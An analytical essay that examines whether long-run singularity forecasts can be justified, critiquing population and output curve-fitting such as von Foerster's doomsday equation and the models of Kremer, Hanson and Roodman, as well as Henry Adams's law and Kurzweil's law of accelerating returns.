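# Can long-run predictions of a technological singularity be justified?

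## What a singularity forecast claims

A technological singularity is a predicted point at which technology changes so fast that human affairs can no longer continue as we know them. Forecasters usually expect machine intelligence to cause it, and many give a date. However, different writers have used the term for quite different events.

### From von Neumann's remark to nine meanings

The term goes back to a conversation between the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memoir of his late friend, Ulam (1958) recalled discussing the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in human life. He wrote that these seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops having a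 finite or well-defined value, as 1/x does when x is zero.

Later writers have read a prediction into Ulam's sentence. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, describes von Neumann as forecasting the arrival of the singularity, although the sentence only paraphrases one conversation, does not make clear which of the two men chose the word, and mentions neither a date nor thinking machines. In his 1955 Fortune essay *Can We Survive Technology?*, von Neumann himself wrote of a "rapidly maturing crisis", but he meant that technology had run out of geographical and political room, and he looked only about 25 years ahead.

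According to Ulam, von Neumann knew history in minute detail and made forecasts by projecting it forward through "a sort of analytic continuation". In mathematics, analytic continuation extends a function beyond the region where it was first defined. Most of his guesses about the approach and course of the Second World War proved right. After the war he thought another calamity was extremely likely and almost immediate, but it did not come.

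Half a century after Ulam's memoir, Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings of the term in the literature and found that most of the discussion fell into three groups. The first is accelerating change, in which technology grows exponentially or faster and the economy and society change with it. Its best-known advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The second is the intelligence explosion, in which machines that design better machines cause runaway growth in machine intelligence. The statistician I. J. Good described it in 1965. The third is a prediction horizon, beyond which rapid change or the arrival of superhuman minds makes the future impossible to predict from present knowledge. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, gave the idea this form, and it is usually compared to the event horizon of a black hole, past which no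 outside observer can see. Sandberg's list also includes a meaning contrary to the usual view, in which the singularity is the moment when change is fastest and begins to slow.

The bolder versions of these ideas conflict, though people often treat them as one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), gave the example of someone who extends Moore's law, the doubling of computer hardware's capacity about every two years, to 2099, past the point at which machines become smarter than people. A firm believer in the intelligence explosion must object that progress after that point would be far faster than the old curve predicts, while a firm believer in the prediction horizon must object that nobody can say anything about 2099.

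The difference also affects what the evidence can show. Attempts to chart the pace of change over centuries assume that the singularity will result from a process already under way. A smooth curve that fits the historical data well is evidence about accelerating change, but Sandberg judged that such data can probably neither support nor undermine the other two ideas.

### Three shapes of growth

Accelerating change can follow more than one curve, and whether a forecast contains a date depends on which one it uses. Sandberg writes the basic equation as X′ = gX^φ, where X is the growing quantity, X′ is the amount it gains per unit of time, and g is a constant. The exponent φ sets how strongly the size of X affects its growth.

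When φ equals 1, growth is exponential. The quantity grows by the same percentage every year, so it doubles at equal intervals. At 3 percent a year it doubles about every 23 years, and it has a finite value at every date. When φ is greater than 1, the percentage itself rises as the quantity rises, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. The standard case is hyperbolic growth, such as x = 100/(100 − t), with t in years. This satisfies x′ = x²/100, so φ is 2 and the growth rate is x percent a year. The rate starts at 1 percent and reaches 2 percent when x has doubled, at t = 50, so the next doubling takes half as long. x reaches 4 at t = 75 and 8 at t = 87.5. The doubling times of 50, 25, 12.5 years and so on add up to 100, so x doubles infinitely many times within a century.

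For most of that century the hyperbola stays below an exponential that also starts at 1 and grows by 3 percent a year. At year 50 the exponential has reached 4.4 and the hyperbola only 2. The hyperbola catches up just before year 94, when both are close to 16. By year 100 the exponential is at 19 and the hyperbola has no finite value.

Hardly anyone expects infinite progress. Sandberg compares the infinities in growth models with those in Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity, which mark where each theory stops applying. Since no real quantity becomes infinite, a hyperbolic formula that reaches infinity at t = 100 must fail by then, and it may fail much sooner.

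The philosopher David Thorstad points out in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that whether exponential growth counts as "accelerating" depends on the measure. The absolute amount gained each year rises, but the percentage stays the same. Exponential growth can also be too slow for a singularity. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2 percent a year, but 20 years with a doubling every two years.

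The S-curve, or logistic curve, adds a ceiling. Its equation is X′ = r(K − X)X, where K is the ceiling and r is a constant. While X is tiny compared with K, the term in brackets hardly changes and growth is almost exponential. Absolute growth is fastest when X is half of K, and it falls toward zero as X approaches K.

All three curves look alike early on, which is a problem for forecasters. In the table, each quantity starts at 1 and initially grows by 1 percent a year. The S-curve has a ceiling of 10.

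| Year | Hyperbola | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.11 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 20 | 1.25 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| 50 | 2.00 | 1.64 | 1.62 |
| 75 | 4.00 | 2.11 | 2.04 |
| 100 | infinite | 2.70 | 2.52 |
| 200 | no value | 7.32 | 5.06 |
| 400 | no value | 53.5 | 9.04 |

After twenty years, a measurement error of 3 percent would hide any difference between the exponential, the hyperbola and the S-curve. The hyperbola eventually becomes distinguishable from the other two, but after a century the S-curve is only about 7 percent below the exponential, and a higher ceiling would make that gap smaller. Yet the S-curve and exponential forecasts for year 400 differ by a factor of six.

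Forecasters have disagreed in this way over real data. Theodore Modis collected turning points in the history of the universe and of life, and found that a single S-curve fitted them best, with the present about halfway along it. Sandberg reports that Kurzweil replotted the same points and concluded that the rate of fundamental change doubles every decade. Forecasts of a ceiling can also be wrong. Fisher and Severini (2025) note in *Making AI Inevitable* that Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use in the early 2000s and expected it to level off at around 72 percent, but in the United States it has since reached about 92 percent. Even there, the maximum possible share was known, which is not true of the history of technology as a whole. To choose between the curves early on, a forecaster needs information besides the curve, such as knowledge of what drives the growth and what might exhaust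 it.

### Four strengths of claim

Forecasters also differ in how much they claim. They may claim that a singularity is possible, that it will happen if a specified condition is met, that it has a specified probability of happening by a specified date, or that it is inevitable. Each claim needs a different kind of support, and people often treat a good argument for a weaker claim as an argument for a stronger one.

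Showing that an event is possible only requires describing a way it could happen that breaks no known law of nature. For example, David Chalmers argues in *The Singularity* (2010) that the human brain is a machine, and that a close enough simulation of it would be artificial intelligence. If he is right, human-level AI is possible. But possibility alone gives no reason to expect the event, as Thorstad stresses against defenders of the intelligence explosion. He thinks sustained, very fast growth is so unusual that its advocates must provide strong positive evidence for it.

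A conditional claim needs a mechanism, a reason why the condition would bring about the result. Chalmers's main argument has this form. He argues that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human, then AI more intelligent than any human, then AI as far above the best human minds as these are above a mouse. He allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others, and he qualifies every step with the words "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, lack of interest, or a decision to forbid the research. He does not define a defeater as whatever would prevent a singularity, because the argument would then be almost true by definition. Any conditional forecast must likewise define its condition without reference to the outcome. Someone can accept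 such a claim and still think the condition is unlikely to hold.

To put a probability on a date, a forecaster must add to the conditional claim estimates of how likely its condition is, how reliable each step is, and how long the whole process takes. Because uncertainty compounds, a reader who gave each of Chalmers's three steps an 80 percent chance, given the one before, would arrive at 51 percent for the conclusion, before allowing for defeaters. Chalmers put his own credence in human-level AI before 2100 at over one-half, and that figure covers only the first step. Such probabilities are hard to check. If a forecaster makes many predictions at 70 percent, others can count whether about seven in ten come true, but a singularity would happen once at most, and no outcome refutes a single forecast of 70 percent. Support for such a forecast has to come from the reasons behind each number and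 from the forecaster's record on other questions.

To say that a singularity is inevitable is a much stronger claim than to say it is very probable. It requires ruling out everything that could prevent one, including war, a ban, an undiscovered limit to progress, and research that gets harder faster than the number of researchers grows. No amount of past data can do that, as the table shows on a small scale. That would require a law, meaning a universal statement that holds wherever its conditions hold, and a guarantee that those conditions will persist.

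Fisher and Severini's classification of views in the AI debate roughly fits this scale. They distinguish "transformationalists", who expect continued AI development to change society profoundly, from "skeptics", who doubt it, and divide each group into strong and weak varieties. Strong transformationalists claim that the change is inevitable. Fisher and Severini include Vinge (for a 1983 article), Kurzweil (who has called the singularity our "destiny"), Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI in this group. Their example of a weak transformationalist is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2009 that a posthuman future depends on whether current technological trends continue and whether superintelligence is feasible. He thought both conditions were likely but not certain, so his claim is partly conditional and partly probabilistic.

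However, individuals change position on the scale. Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, claimed much less than inevitability. The first of his two main points was that superhuman intelligence looked like "a plausible eventuality if our technical progress proceeds" for a few more years.

Weak skeptics such as Modis are themselves forecasters who share the transformationalists' confidence that long-run curves are informative, but disagree about which curve is right. The strong skeptics are a more mixed group. Margaret Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science, and the economist Daron Acemoglu distrust all long-range technological prediction and refuse to put a probability on the distant future. Acemoglu deliberately limited his own estimate of AI's effects to ten years. Fisher and Severini also count John Searle as a strong skeptic, but on their reading he denies that non-biological intelligence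 is possible, which is itself a confident claim about all future machines. Chalmers responds to Searle's objection by measuring intelligence by behavior alone, and observes that machines with superintelligent output would transform the world whether or not they had minds.

Fisher and Severini conclude that transformationalists carry a heavy burden of proof. They must show that non-biological intelligence is feasible and recognizable, that the historical process stays much the same in the long term, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. The requirement of exponential growth is too strict for some kinds of singularity. Sandberg describes a "linear takeover", in which machine ability rises by the same amount each year and eventually passes a fixed human level. The requirement about history is harder to avoid for anyone who argues from past curves, and it has its own literature.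 Historicism, in the philosopher Karl Popper's sense, is the view that social science should predict the course of history by finding its laws, patterns or trends. The pro-naturalistic assumption adds that scholars can study and predict history using the methods of physics. Fisher and Severini report that the systems theorist Graeme Snooks has accused Kurzweil of unscientific historicism, while himself calling for a more dynamic model of the same cosmic and human patterns. If Snooks used such a model to predict where history is going, he too would be a historicist by Popper's definition.

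## Fitting curves to the history of population and output

Two thousand years ago the world had roughly 300 million people, and the population took more than 1,600 years to double. It reached 1 billion in 1804, 2 billion in 1927 and 4 billion in 1974, so those two doublings took 123 years and 47 years. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette (2001) cite such figures as evidence that the population grew faster than exponentially for most of recorded history, since exponential growth has a constant doubling time. Estimates of world economic output follow a similar pattern. Several researchers have fitted curves to these records and found that the curves reach infinity this century, though one of their forecasts, for 13 November 2026, has already failed.

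### How a growth equation produces a date

The argument starts from the equation dx/dt = kx^(1+e), which is Sandberg's growth equation with his exponent φ written as 1 + e (here e is not the constant 2.718). The variable x is population or output, and k is a positive constant. The proportional growth rate is then kx^e, which rises with x whenever e is above zero.

To find out when x becomes infinite, collect the terms in x on one side and integrate. With a starting value of x₀, the result is

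x^(−e) = x₀^(−e) − ekt

The right-hand side falls by the same amount every year, so it reaches zero after a finite time, T = 1/(ekx₀^e). At that point x^(−e) is zero, so x is infinite. Since kx₀^e is the initial growth rate, the wait is 1 divided by the product of e and that rate. If growth starts at 1 percent a year, the wait is 100 years when e is 1 and 1,000 years when e is 0.1. Any value of e above zero gives a date, provided the equation holds until then.

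A finite date for the singularity also depends on treating growth as continuous. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, derive hyperbolic growth from a model in which new things arise from combinations of existing ones. For population they count pairs, because reproduction takes two people. A population of N contains about N²/2 pairs, so growth is proportional to N² and e is 1. But their underlying model moves in steps, and the population is finite after any finite number of steps. It becomes infinite only when they shrink the steps to zero. The stepwise and continuous versions differ increasingly near the supposed singularity, where a forecaster most needs an accurate curve.

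### The doomsday equation

In November 1960 *Science* published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois. Von Foerster was a physicist and a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. Biologists usually assumed that a population's growth rate falls as crowding increases. This assumption gives an S-curve, which fit the growth of fruit fly populations in milk bottles well enough. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought humans might be different because they can communicate and form coalitions against natural hazards, so a larger population might live better and grow faster.

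They therefore made the growth rate rise with a power of the population, as in the equation above, and used least squares to fit the resulting curve to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ. The formula they obtained was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. They gave the date a margin of 5.5 years either way, and the estimates typically lay about 7 percent from the curve. The decimal .87 corresponds to 13 November. Because the exponent 0.99 is so close to 1, the curve is almost exactly hyperbolic, with e at about 1.01, and each doubling takes about half of the time remaining.

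The table compares the formula with recorded populations, in billions. The figures up to 1987 come from Johansen and Sornette, and the later ones from *World Population (2024 and historical)* (2024), an online table of population estimates.

| Year | Formula | Recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

For three decades the actual population exceeded the formula's prediction. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds that the population was still higher in 1994, about halfway to doomsday, while SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) says it fell below the prediction around 1993. According to SciTechDaily, the equation was more accurate through the 1970s and 1980s than most demographers' projections, and textbooks in genetics,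 ecology and demography cited it, usually at face value. By 2020 its prediction was more than three times the actual population.

The growth rate departed from the formula much earlier than the totals did. The formula requires a rate of 0.99 divided by the years remaining, which is 1.5 percent in 1960, 3.7 percent in 2000 and 14 percent in 2020. Worldometer's *World Population* puts the actual peak at 2.09 percent, in the late 1960s. The rate had fallen to 1.39 percent by 2000 and 0.97 percent by 2020. The doubling from 4 to 8 billion, which ended in 2022, took 48 years, slightly longer than the doubling before it. Judged only by the totals, the forecast would have seemed to be succeeding for more than twenty years after the growth rate stopped rising.

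Falling fertility explains the departure. In Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), the demographer Dean Spears says the forecasters misunderstood why population was growing. Better nutrition, sanitation and the germ theory of disease kept more children alive, while families were not having many more of them. Death rates can only fall so far, and once most children survive, parents tend to have fewer. World fertility fell from about 5.3 births per woman in 1963 to 3.3 in 1990 and 2.2 in 2026 (Statistics Times, *Demographics of World*). Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimate that humanity is now probably below replacement fertility, the level at which each generation just replaces itself, in a paper excerpted by Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026). The United Nations (2024) expects population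 to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

Von Foerster's equation combined births and deaths into a single growth rate, so it could not distinguish acceleration due to larger families from acceleration due to falling mortality, which cannot continue indefinitely. Von Foerster and his co-authors thought the outcome could be avoided. They proposed a "peoplo-stat", a social control mechanism that would keep the average family to a little above two children, and something like this came about, mostly without central control. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, the historian Alan MacEachern wonders whether they meant the article seriously, noting that von Foerster had trained as a magician and never wrote about demography again.

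They had already found one limit to the formula. Extended backwards, it puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. They explained that the assumption of communication between people loses its meaning that far back. The formula's close fit over two thousand years didn't show when that assumption would fail in the future.

### Kremer's explanation

A curve is more trustworthy if we know what causes it. The economist Michael Kremer proposed a cause in *Population Growth and Technological Change: One Million B.C. to 1990* (1993). He starts from the premise that ideas are "nonrival", meaning that one person's use of an idea does not prevent anyone else from using it. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, a population twice as large produces twice as many inventions, and everyone can benefit from all of them.

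Kremer combined this with Thomas Malthus's view that population expands until food runs short. In simplified form, let A be the level of technology and N the population. Income per person is A/N^b, with b between 0 and 1, so it rises with technology but falls as more people share a fixed amount of land. Population always adjusts until income is back at subsistence, so N^b rises in proportion to A, and population grows at the growth rate of technology divided by b. If technology grows at a rate gN, because every person contributes ideas, population grows at a rate (g/b)N. This is the equation for hyperbolic growth with e equal to 1.

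Kremer tested the prediction on published population estimates going back a million years. He regressed the growth rate in each period on the population at the start of that period and found that each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point of extra annual growth. Population size accounted for about 92 percent of the variation in growth rates.

Kremer's second test compared separate regions, so it did not depend on the shape of the world curve. Around 10,000 BC rising seas cut the land bridges between several parts of the world, leaving populations that could not exchange ideas until European voyagers arrived. If Kremer is right, the larger populations should have advanced faster. By about 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, while the people of tiny Flinders Island, between Tasmania and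 the mainland, had died out. This order fits the prediction, but there are only five cases, and the regions also differed in climate and in which plants and animals could be domesticated.

Kremer's theory does not imply that the acceleration must continue. He also considered a version in which people become rich enough to escape the Malthusian condition and population growth falls at high incomes. That version accounts for both the long acceleration and its end.

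### Steps, oscillations and random shocks

In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson fitted a combination of exponential curves to estimates of world output covering two million years. Each curve represents a "growth mode" with its own constant doubling time. In one version, output doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. Each mode grew more than a hundred times faster than the one before it, and hunting and farming each expanded output by a factor of a few hundred before the next mode took over.

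Hanson thought this pattern weakly suggested that a new mode might arrive within the next century, with a doubling time measured in days. Output in his model never becomes infinite in finite time, because each mode grows exponentially. The forecast is based on only two completed transitions, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry. In addition, the fitted industrial mode doubles every 6.3 years, which means growth of almost 12 percent a year, a rate the world economy has never approached.

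The physicists Johansen and Sornette returned to a single accelerating curve. They used United Nations population figures from year 0 to 1998, estimates of world output, and stock market indices, including a reconstructed Dow Jones index from 1790 onward. They began with the S-curve equation but let its ceiling rise with population, because technology increases the number of people the Earth can support. If the ceiling rises fast enough, growth never levels off, and the equation becomes the one that gives an infinite population at a finite date.

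A plain curve of this kind put the population singularity at about 2078. Johansen and Sornette then added oscillations that become more frequent as the critical date approaches, a pattern known from the physics of materials that crack under load. The best fit with oscillations gave 2056, and another solution gave 2079. To test the result, they refitted the curve after removing points from the beginning or end of the series, or adding one. Seven of the eight versions gave 2052, plus or minus 10 years, and the exception was the version that ended in 1970.

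That margin covers only the effect of changing a few data points while keeping the same formula and family of solutions. The simpler formula gives 2078, well outside the margin. With seven adjustable numbers and a short population series, a good fit is also easier to get than it looks. Their best Dow Jones fit gave 2053, close to the population date, but they had discarded most candidate fits because the parameters fell outside a range chosen from earlier studies of market crashes.

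Johansen and Sornette also used their stock market fit to forecast that the Dow would reach 36,000 to 40,000 between 2018 and 2020, and 100,000 in 2026. The Dow ended 2020 at about 30,600 and first closed above 40,000 in May 2024. They had warned that their extrapolation would become unreliable near the critical date, but it was already too high three decades before then.

A prosperous century leaves the next one richer and may speed up its growth, but the earlier curves treat every departure from the trend as noise with no lasting effect. David Roodman, then at the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, addressed this weakness in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) with a stochastic model, in which random shocks enter continuously and affect everything that follows. He fitted it to estimates of gross world product from 10,000 BC to 2019. The model gives a distribution of possible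 futures, and the median date at which output becomes infinite was 2047.

Roodman did not believe that output would become infinite. He took the result as a sign that the model left something out, and he showed that adding natural resources that production can use up may turn an explosion into a collapse. He also found that growth in recent decades was slower than the model would have predicted from earlier history. His probabilities account for random variation but assume the equation is right, so they leave out the possibility that it stopped applying around 1970.

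### The quality of the ancient data

All these fits rely on estimates for periods when nobody counted the world's population, let alone measured its output. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the University of Oxford, examined how well founded the standard estimates and several newer archaeological datasets were, and whether they showed the growth rate rising in proportion to the size of the economy. He concluded that growth clearly accelerated in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but that the earlier figures are too close to guesswork to establish a steady acceleration before then.

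This criticism matters because modern data strongly influence the result. Before about 1600, the world's population was below 600 million and grew slowly. It later reached billions and grew much faster. A line drawn through data from both periods will slope upward and fit well even if the growth rate followed no trend for ten thousand years and then jumped once. Kremer's high correlation therefore cannot distinguish a continuous feedback from a single industrial takeoff. His comparison of isolated regions gives some independent support for the feedback, but it doesn't help predict when a singularity would occur.

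The datasets are also not independent of each other. Hanson used output estimates by the economist J. Bradford DeLong, as did Johansen and Sornette. DeLong had built his early figures from population estimates and an assumed link between population growth and income, so the population and output curves agree partly because of how he made the output series. Johansen and Sornette themselves note that population figures for past centuries all come from some kind of statistical regression, so a smooth curve fitted to them may partly recover the smoothing that earlier scholars introduced.

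Defenders of the single curve can reply that Garfinkel's doubts apply equally to Hanson's steps. Nielsen (2017) argues in *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* that the industrial takeoff is an illusion created by how people draw the graph. If growth is hyperbolic, 1 divided by the population falls along a straight line, which has no point where a slow era gives way to a fast one. Nielsen finds such lines in the data compiled by the economic historian Angus Maddison. But this reciprocal is large when population is small, so the early centuries, which have the least reliable figures, take up most of the graph's height.

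The date of the singularity also depends heavily on the series used. When extended, Nielsen's line for population reaches zero in 2045 and the line for output reaches zero in 1979. No singularity occurred in 1979 because, by Nielsen's account, both series had begun to depart from the hyperbola around 1950. The table lists the dates from the different fits.

| Fit | Series | Date of infinity |
|---|---|---|
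| Von Foerster and colleagues | population | 2026 |
| Johansen and Sornette, plain curve | population | 2078 |
| Johansen and Sornette, with oscillations | population | 2056 |
| Nielsen | population | 2045 |
| Nielsen | output | 1979 |
| Roodman (median) | output | 2047 |

The dates predicted from population data alone span half a century, even though all the fits describe largely the same history. A forecaster who quotes only one date and its margin of error leaves out most of the uncertainty.

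### The slowdown and the possible return of feedback

The slowdown in population growth has changed the predicted date more than any of these choices. The waiting time until the singularity is 1/(e × growth rate). With e = 1, the peak growth rate of about 2.1 percent a year gives a wait of 48 years, while Worldometer's figure of about 0.85 percent for 2025 gives 118 years. The predicted date has moved from around 2018 to around 2143, and it will keep getting later if growth continues to fall.

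Johansen and Sornette would expect growth to slow shortly before the critical date, because friction and finite size always round off a singularity in physical systems. Population growth peaked about 80 years before their date, which is only 4 percent of the period they studied, and they suggest that humanity has already entered the transition to a new regime. But this makes the forecast compatible with both faster and slower growth. A population that levels off at 10 billion would also count as a new regime, and an ordinary S-curve predicts that outcome.

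A better reply is that one link in Kremer's mechanism broke. In his loop, more people produced more ideas, ideas raised output, and extra output supported more people. The last link failed once richer families began having fewer children. The first two can still work, because technology in Kremer's model grows exponentially with a constant population. In *1960*, a popular essay on von Foerster's equation, Alexander (2019) describes this change as the cancellation of the singularity. He suggests that AI could reverse it by turning money into researchers. In the SSC Podcast (2019) version of the essay, he calls the argument very speculative and credits most of its good ideas to Paul Christiano, an AI researcher.

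Suppose technology grows at a rate gR, where R is the amount of research effort. For most of history, R rose with population, and population rose with technology. If AI systems can do the work of researchers, R can instead rise with the money available to buy and run them. Better technology raises output, and higher output pays for more AI researchers, who improve technology further. If R is proportional to output, and output to technology, the growth rate of technology is again proportional to its level. This is Kremer's hyperbolic equation with AI systems in place of people, and low birth rates would no longer prevent hyperbolic growth.

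The reply explains how acceleration could resume after half a century of slower growth, but it depends on AI being able to replace human researchers in nearly all their tasks, since otherwise the number of people would still limit the pace. It also requires g to stay roughly constant, though new ideas may become harder to find as the easier ones run out. If the feedback loop resumes, its speed will depend on how much machine research a given sum of money can buy. The population record contains no information about that price, so extending the old curve cannot show when growth would accelerate again.

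## Laws of accelerating evolution and technology

A curve fitted to population can stop applying when families change their habits. Some writers believe such curves reflect a law of nature, so acceleration will continue by another route when one closes. If they are right, forecasters can be much more confident about the distant future. The American historian Henry Adams proposed a law of this kind in 1904. Ray Kurzweil's version, a century later, is the best known.

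### Henry Adams and the law of squares

In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), a chapter of his autobiography, Adams measured progress by the useful power that the world got from coal. This had roughly doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, partly because each ton yielded three or four times as much power in 1900 as in 1840. He applied the same rate to ocean steamers. In 1905 a passenger could hire the use of 30,000 horsepower to cross the ocean, and Adams halved this every ten years to get 234 horsepower for 1835. He thought the figure was accurate enough, though he had calculated it rather than looked it up.

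He had no statistics for the years before 1820. For the eighteenth century, he wrote, theory could assume a doubling time of 25 or 50 years, since the exact period mattered little. For longer stretches he suggested squaring the force of one century to get the force of the next, because this was simple and convenient, and he admitted that other formulas would do as well. Yet he called the acceleration "definite and constant as any law of mechanics" and concluded that it would not slow down to suit human convenience. Sixty years of coal figures cannot justify that conclusion. If power use had kept doubling every decade, it would have grown about a thousandfold between 1900 and 2000, but energy use actually grew roughly tenfold.

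Adams gave dates in his 1909 essay "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", printed in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*. He supposed that human thought passes through phases, as ice turns to water and then steam. At first he compared thought to a comet falling toward the sun, but society's power had grown a thousandfold in the nineteenth century, much faster than a comet accelerates. He therefore replaced gravity with a law of squares taken from electricity, under which the length of each phase in years is the square root of the length of the phase before. He first calculated that the "Mechanical Phase", which had lasted 300 years from 1600 to 1900, would be followed by an "Electric Phase" of about 17 years and an "Ethereal Phase" of about four, and that thought would reach the limit of its possibilities in 1921. If the Mechanical Phase lasted another century, the limit would come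 in about 2025, which is the only date Fisher and Severini quote.

The rule has a basic flaw, because the square root of a length of time depends on the unit used to measure it. The table applies the rule to 300 years expressed in four different units.

| Unit | Electric Phase | Ethereal Phase | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 5 years | 8 months | 1905 |
| Years | 17 years | 4 years | 1921 |
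| Decades | 55 years | 23 years | 1978 |
| Centuries | 173 years | 132 years | 2205 |

If Adams had counted in months instead of years, his predicted limit would have come before he wrote the essay. A law of nature cannot depend on the unit of time. The rule itself also contains no limit. If Adams had continued past the Ethereal Phase, the phases would have gone on forever, shrinking toward a length of one year each.

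### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that evolution, including the evolution of technology, builds on its own products. Once DNA existed, organisms had a record of what had worked, and later experiments could start from it. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, but engineers now use existing computers to design new ones. Kurzweil concludes that the rate of progress rises exponentially because each stage provides better tools for the next.

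Kurzweil accepts that no single technology improves forever. Each "paradigm", meaning a particular way of solving a problem, follows an S-curve, and as it matures, research money moves to possible replacements. *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* (Kurzweil, 2004) gives the example of vacuum tubes. Engineers shrank them during the 1950s until the tubes could no longer hold a vacuum, and by about 1960 transistors already had a strong market in portable radios. Kurzweil argues that the replacement begins its own S-curve, and that the successive S-curves join into a continuing exponential.

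Kurzweil's main evidence is a plot of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. They span five paradigms: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law covers only the last of these. The computing speed that a fixed sum could buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

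However, a series of S-curves need not add up to an exponential. Suppose a new paradigm arrives every ten years. Overall growth is exponential if their ceilings are 10, 100 and 1,000, but linear if they are 10, 20 and 30. If each replacement takes longer to arrive than the last, growth slows in both cases. Kurzweil needs the ceilings to rise by a constant factor at regular intervals, and the idea that evolution builds on itself does not guarantee this. He infers this pattern from computing, where a new paradigm had replaced the old one four times. But he claims the law applies to "all of technology, indeed to any true evolutionary process", yet airliners today cruise at about the same speed as those of the early 1960s. He could restrict the law to information technology, where he says it is most precisely measurable, but then he could no longer derive it from the nature of evolution.

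### The equations

Kurzweil's first model has two variables. V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, and that new knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to power. With constants c₁ and c₂, this gives

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V = c₁c₂W

Knowledge and computing power therefore both grow at a constant percentage rate, c₁c₂. The growth is exponential because the feedback is exactly proportional, which is Sandberg's equation with φ equal to 1. If the remaining discoveries were harder, φ would be below 1 and growth would be slower than exponential. Kurzweil calls his assumption conservative because separate innovations multiply each other's effects. This might put φ above 1, but rising difficulty would lower it, and the model has no term for difficulty.

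The 49 machines improved faster than this, with shrinking doubling times. To account for it, Kurzweil adds N, the money spent on computation, which he assumes grows exponentially:

dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂NW

The growth rate of knowledge is now c₁c₂N, so it rises exponentially along with spending. Kurzweil correctly calls the result a double exponential, but the solution he prints isn't one. It has the form V = a(b^(ct))^(dt), which simplifies to ab^(cdt²), so its growth rate rises by the same amount each year, not by the same percentage.

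All the extra acceleration comes from the growth of spending, N. If N levels off, the model returns to ordinary exponential growth. Spending cannot outgrow the economy forever. If it begins at 1 percent of world output and grows by 10 percent a year while output grows by 3 percent, it will equal all of output after 70 years.

For his forecasts Kurzweil uses a separate formula, fitted to the machines. It puts the calculations per second that $1,000 will buy at

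10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

This formula is a true double exponential. The doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to 1.2 years in 2000 and four months in 2100, but Kurzweil acknowledges that growth always stays finite and would look like a rupture only to people with present-day minds. He also uses the formula to estimate that $1,000 will buy the computing capacity of one human brain around 2023 and of all human brains around 2049.

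Kurzweil's formula predicts that $1,000 will buy about 10^58 calculations per second by 2100. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a kilogram of matter could perform at most about 5 × 10^50 operations per second, a number the formula passes around 2090. Kurzweil wrote that computing would not approach the limits of matter and energy during this century. But unless $1,000 can buy millions of kilograms of computer running at Lloyd's limit, growth must fall below his formula's predictions before 2100.

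### Six epochs and a chart of milestones

In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil extended the law to the history of the universe, which he divided into six epochs according to where information resides. The first four describe the past, when information resided first in atoms and molecules, then in DNA, then in brains, and then in human technology as well. The last two are forecasts. In the fifth, which begins with the singularity, technology merges with human intelligence. In the sixth, intelligence spreads from Earth and reorganizes the matter of the universe so that it can compute.

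The book also contains a chart of milestones, such as the origin of life, the first mammals, writing and the computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each one happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next. Both scales are logarithmic, so equal distances stand for equal multiples. The points fall close to a straight line that runs down toward the present, and Kurzweil presents this pattern as evidence of one accelerating process.

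Part of that slope comes from the way the chart is built. If the next milestone has already occurred, the gap after a past milestone can't be longer than the time since that milestone. An event from a thousand years ago can have a gap of at most a thousand years, so recent points have to lie low on the chart. People also tend to remember and list more events from recent times. Suppose a writer chooses ten events, dated 10 billion years ago, 1 billion, 100 million and so on down to 10 years ago. Each gap is nine-tenths of the earlier event's age, and the points form a straight line that converges on the writer's own lifetime, as they would for a writer in 1500 who chose events the same way.

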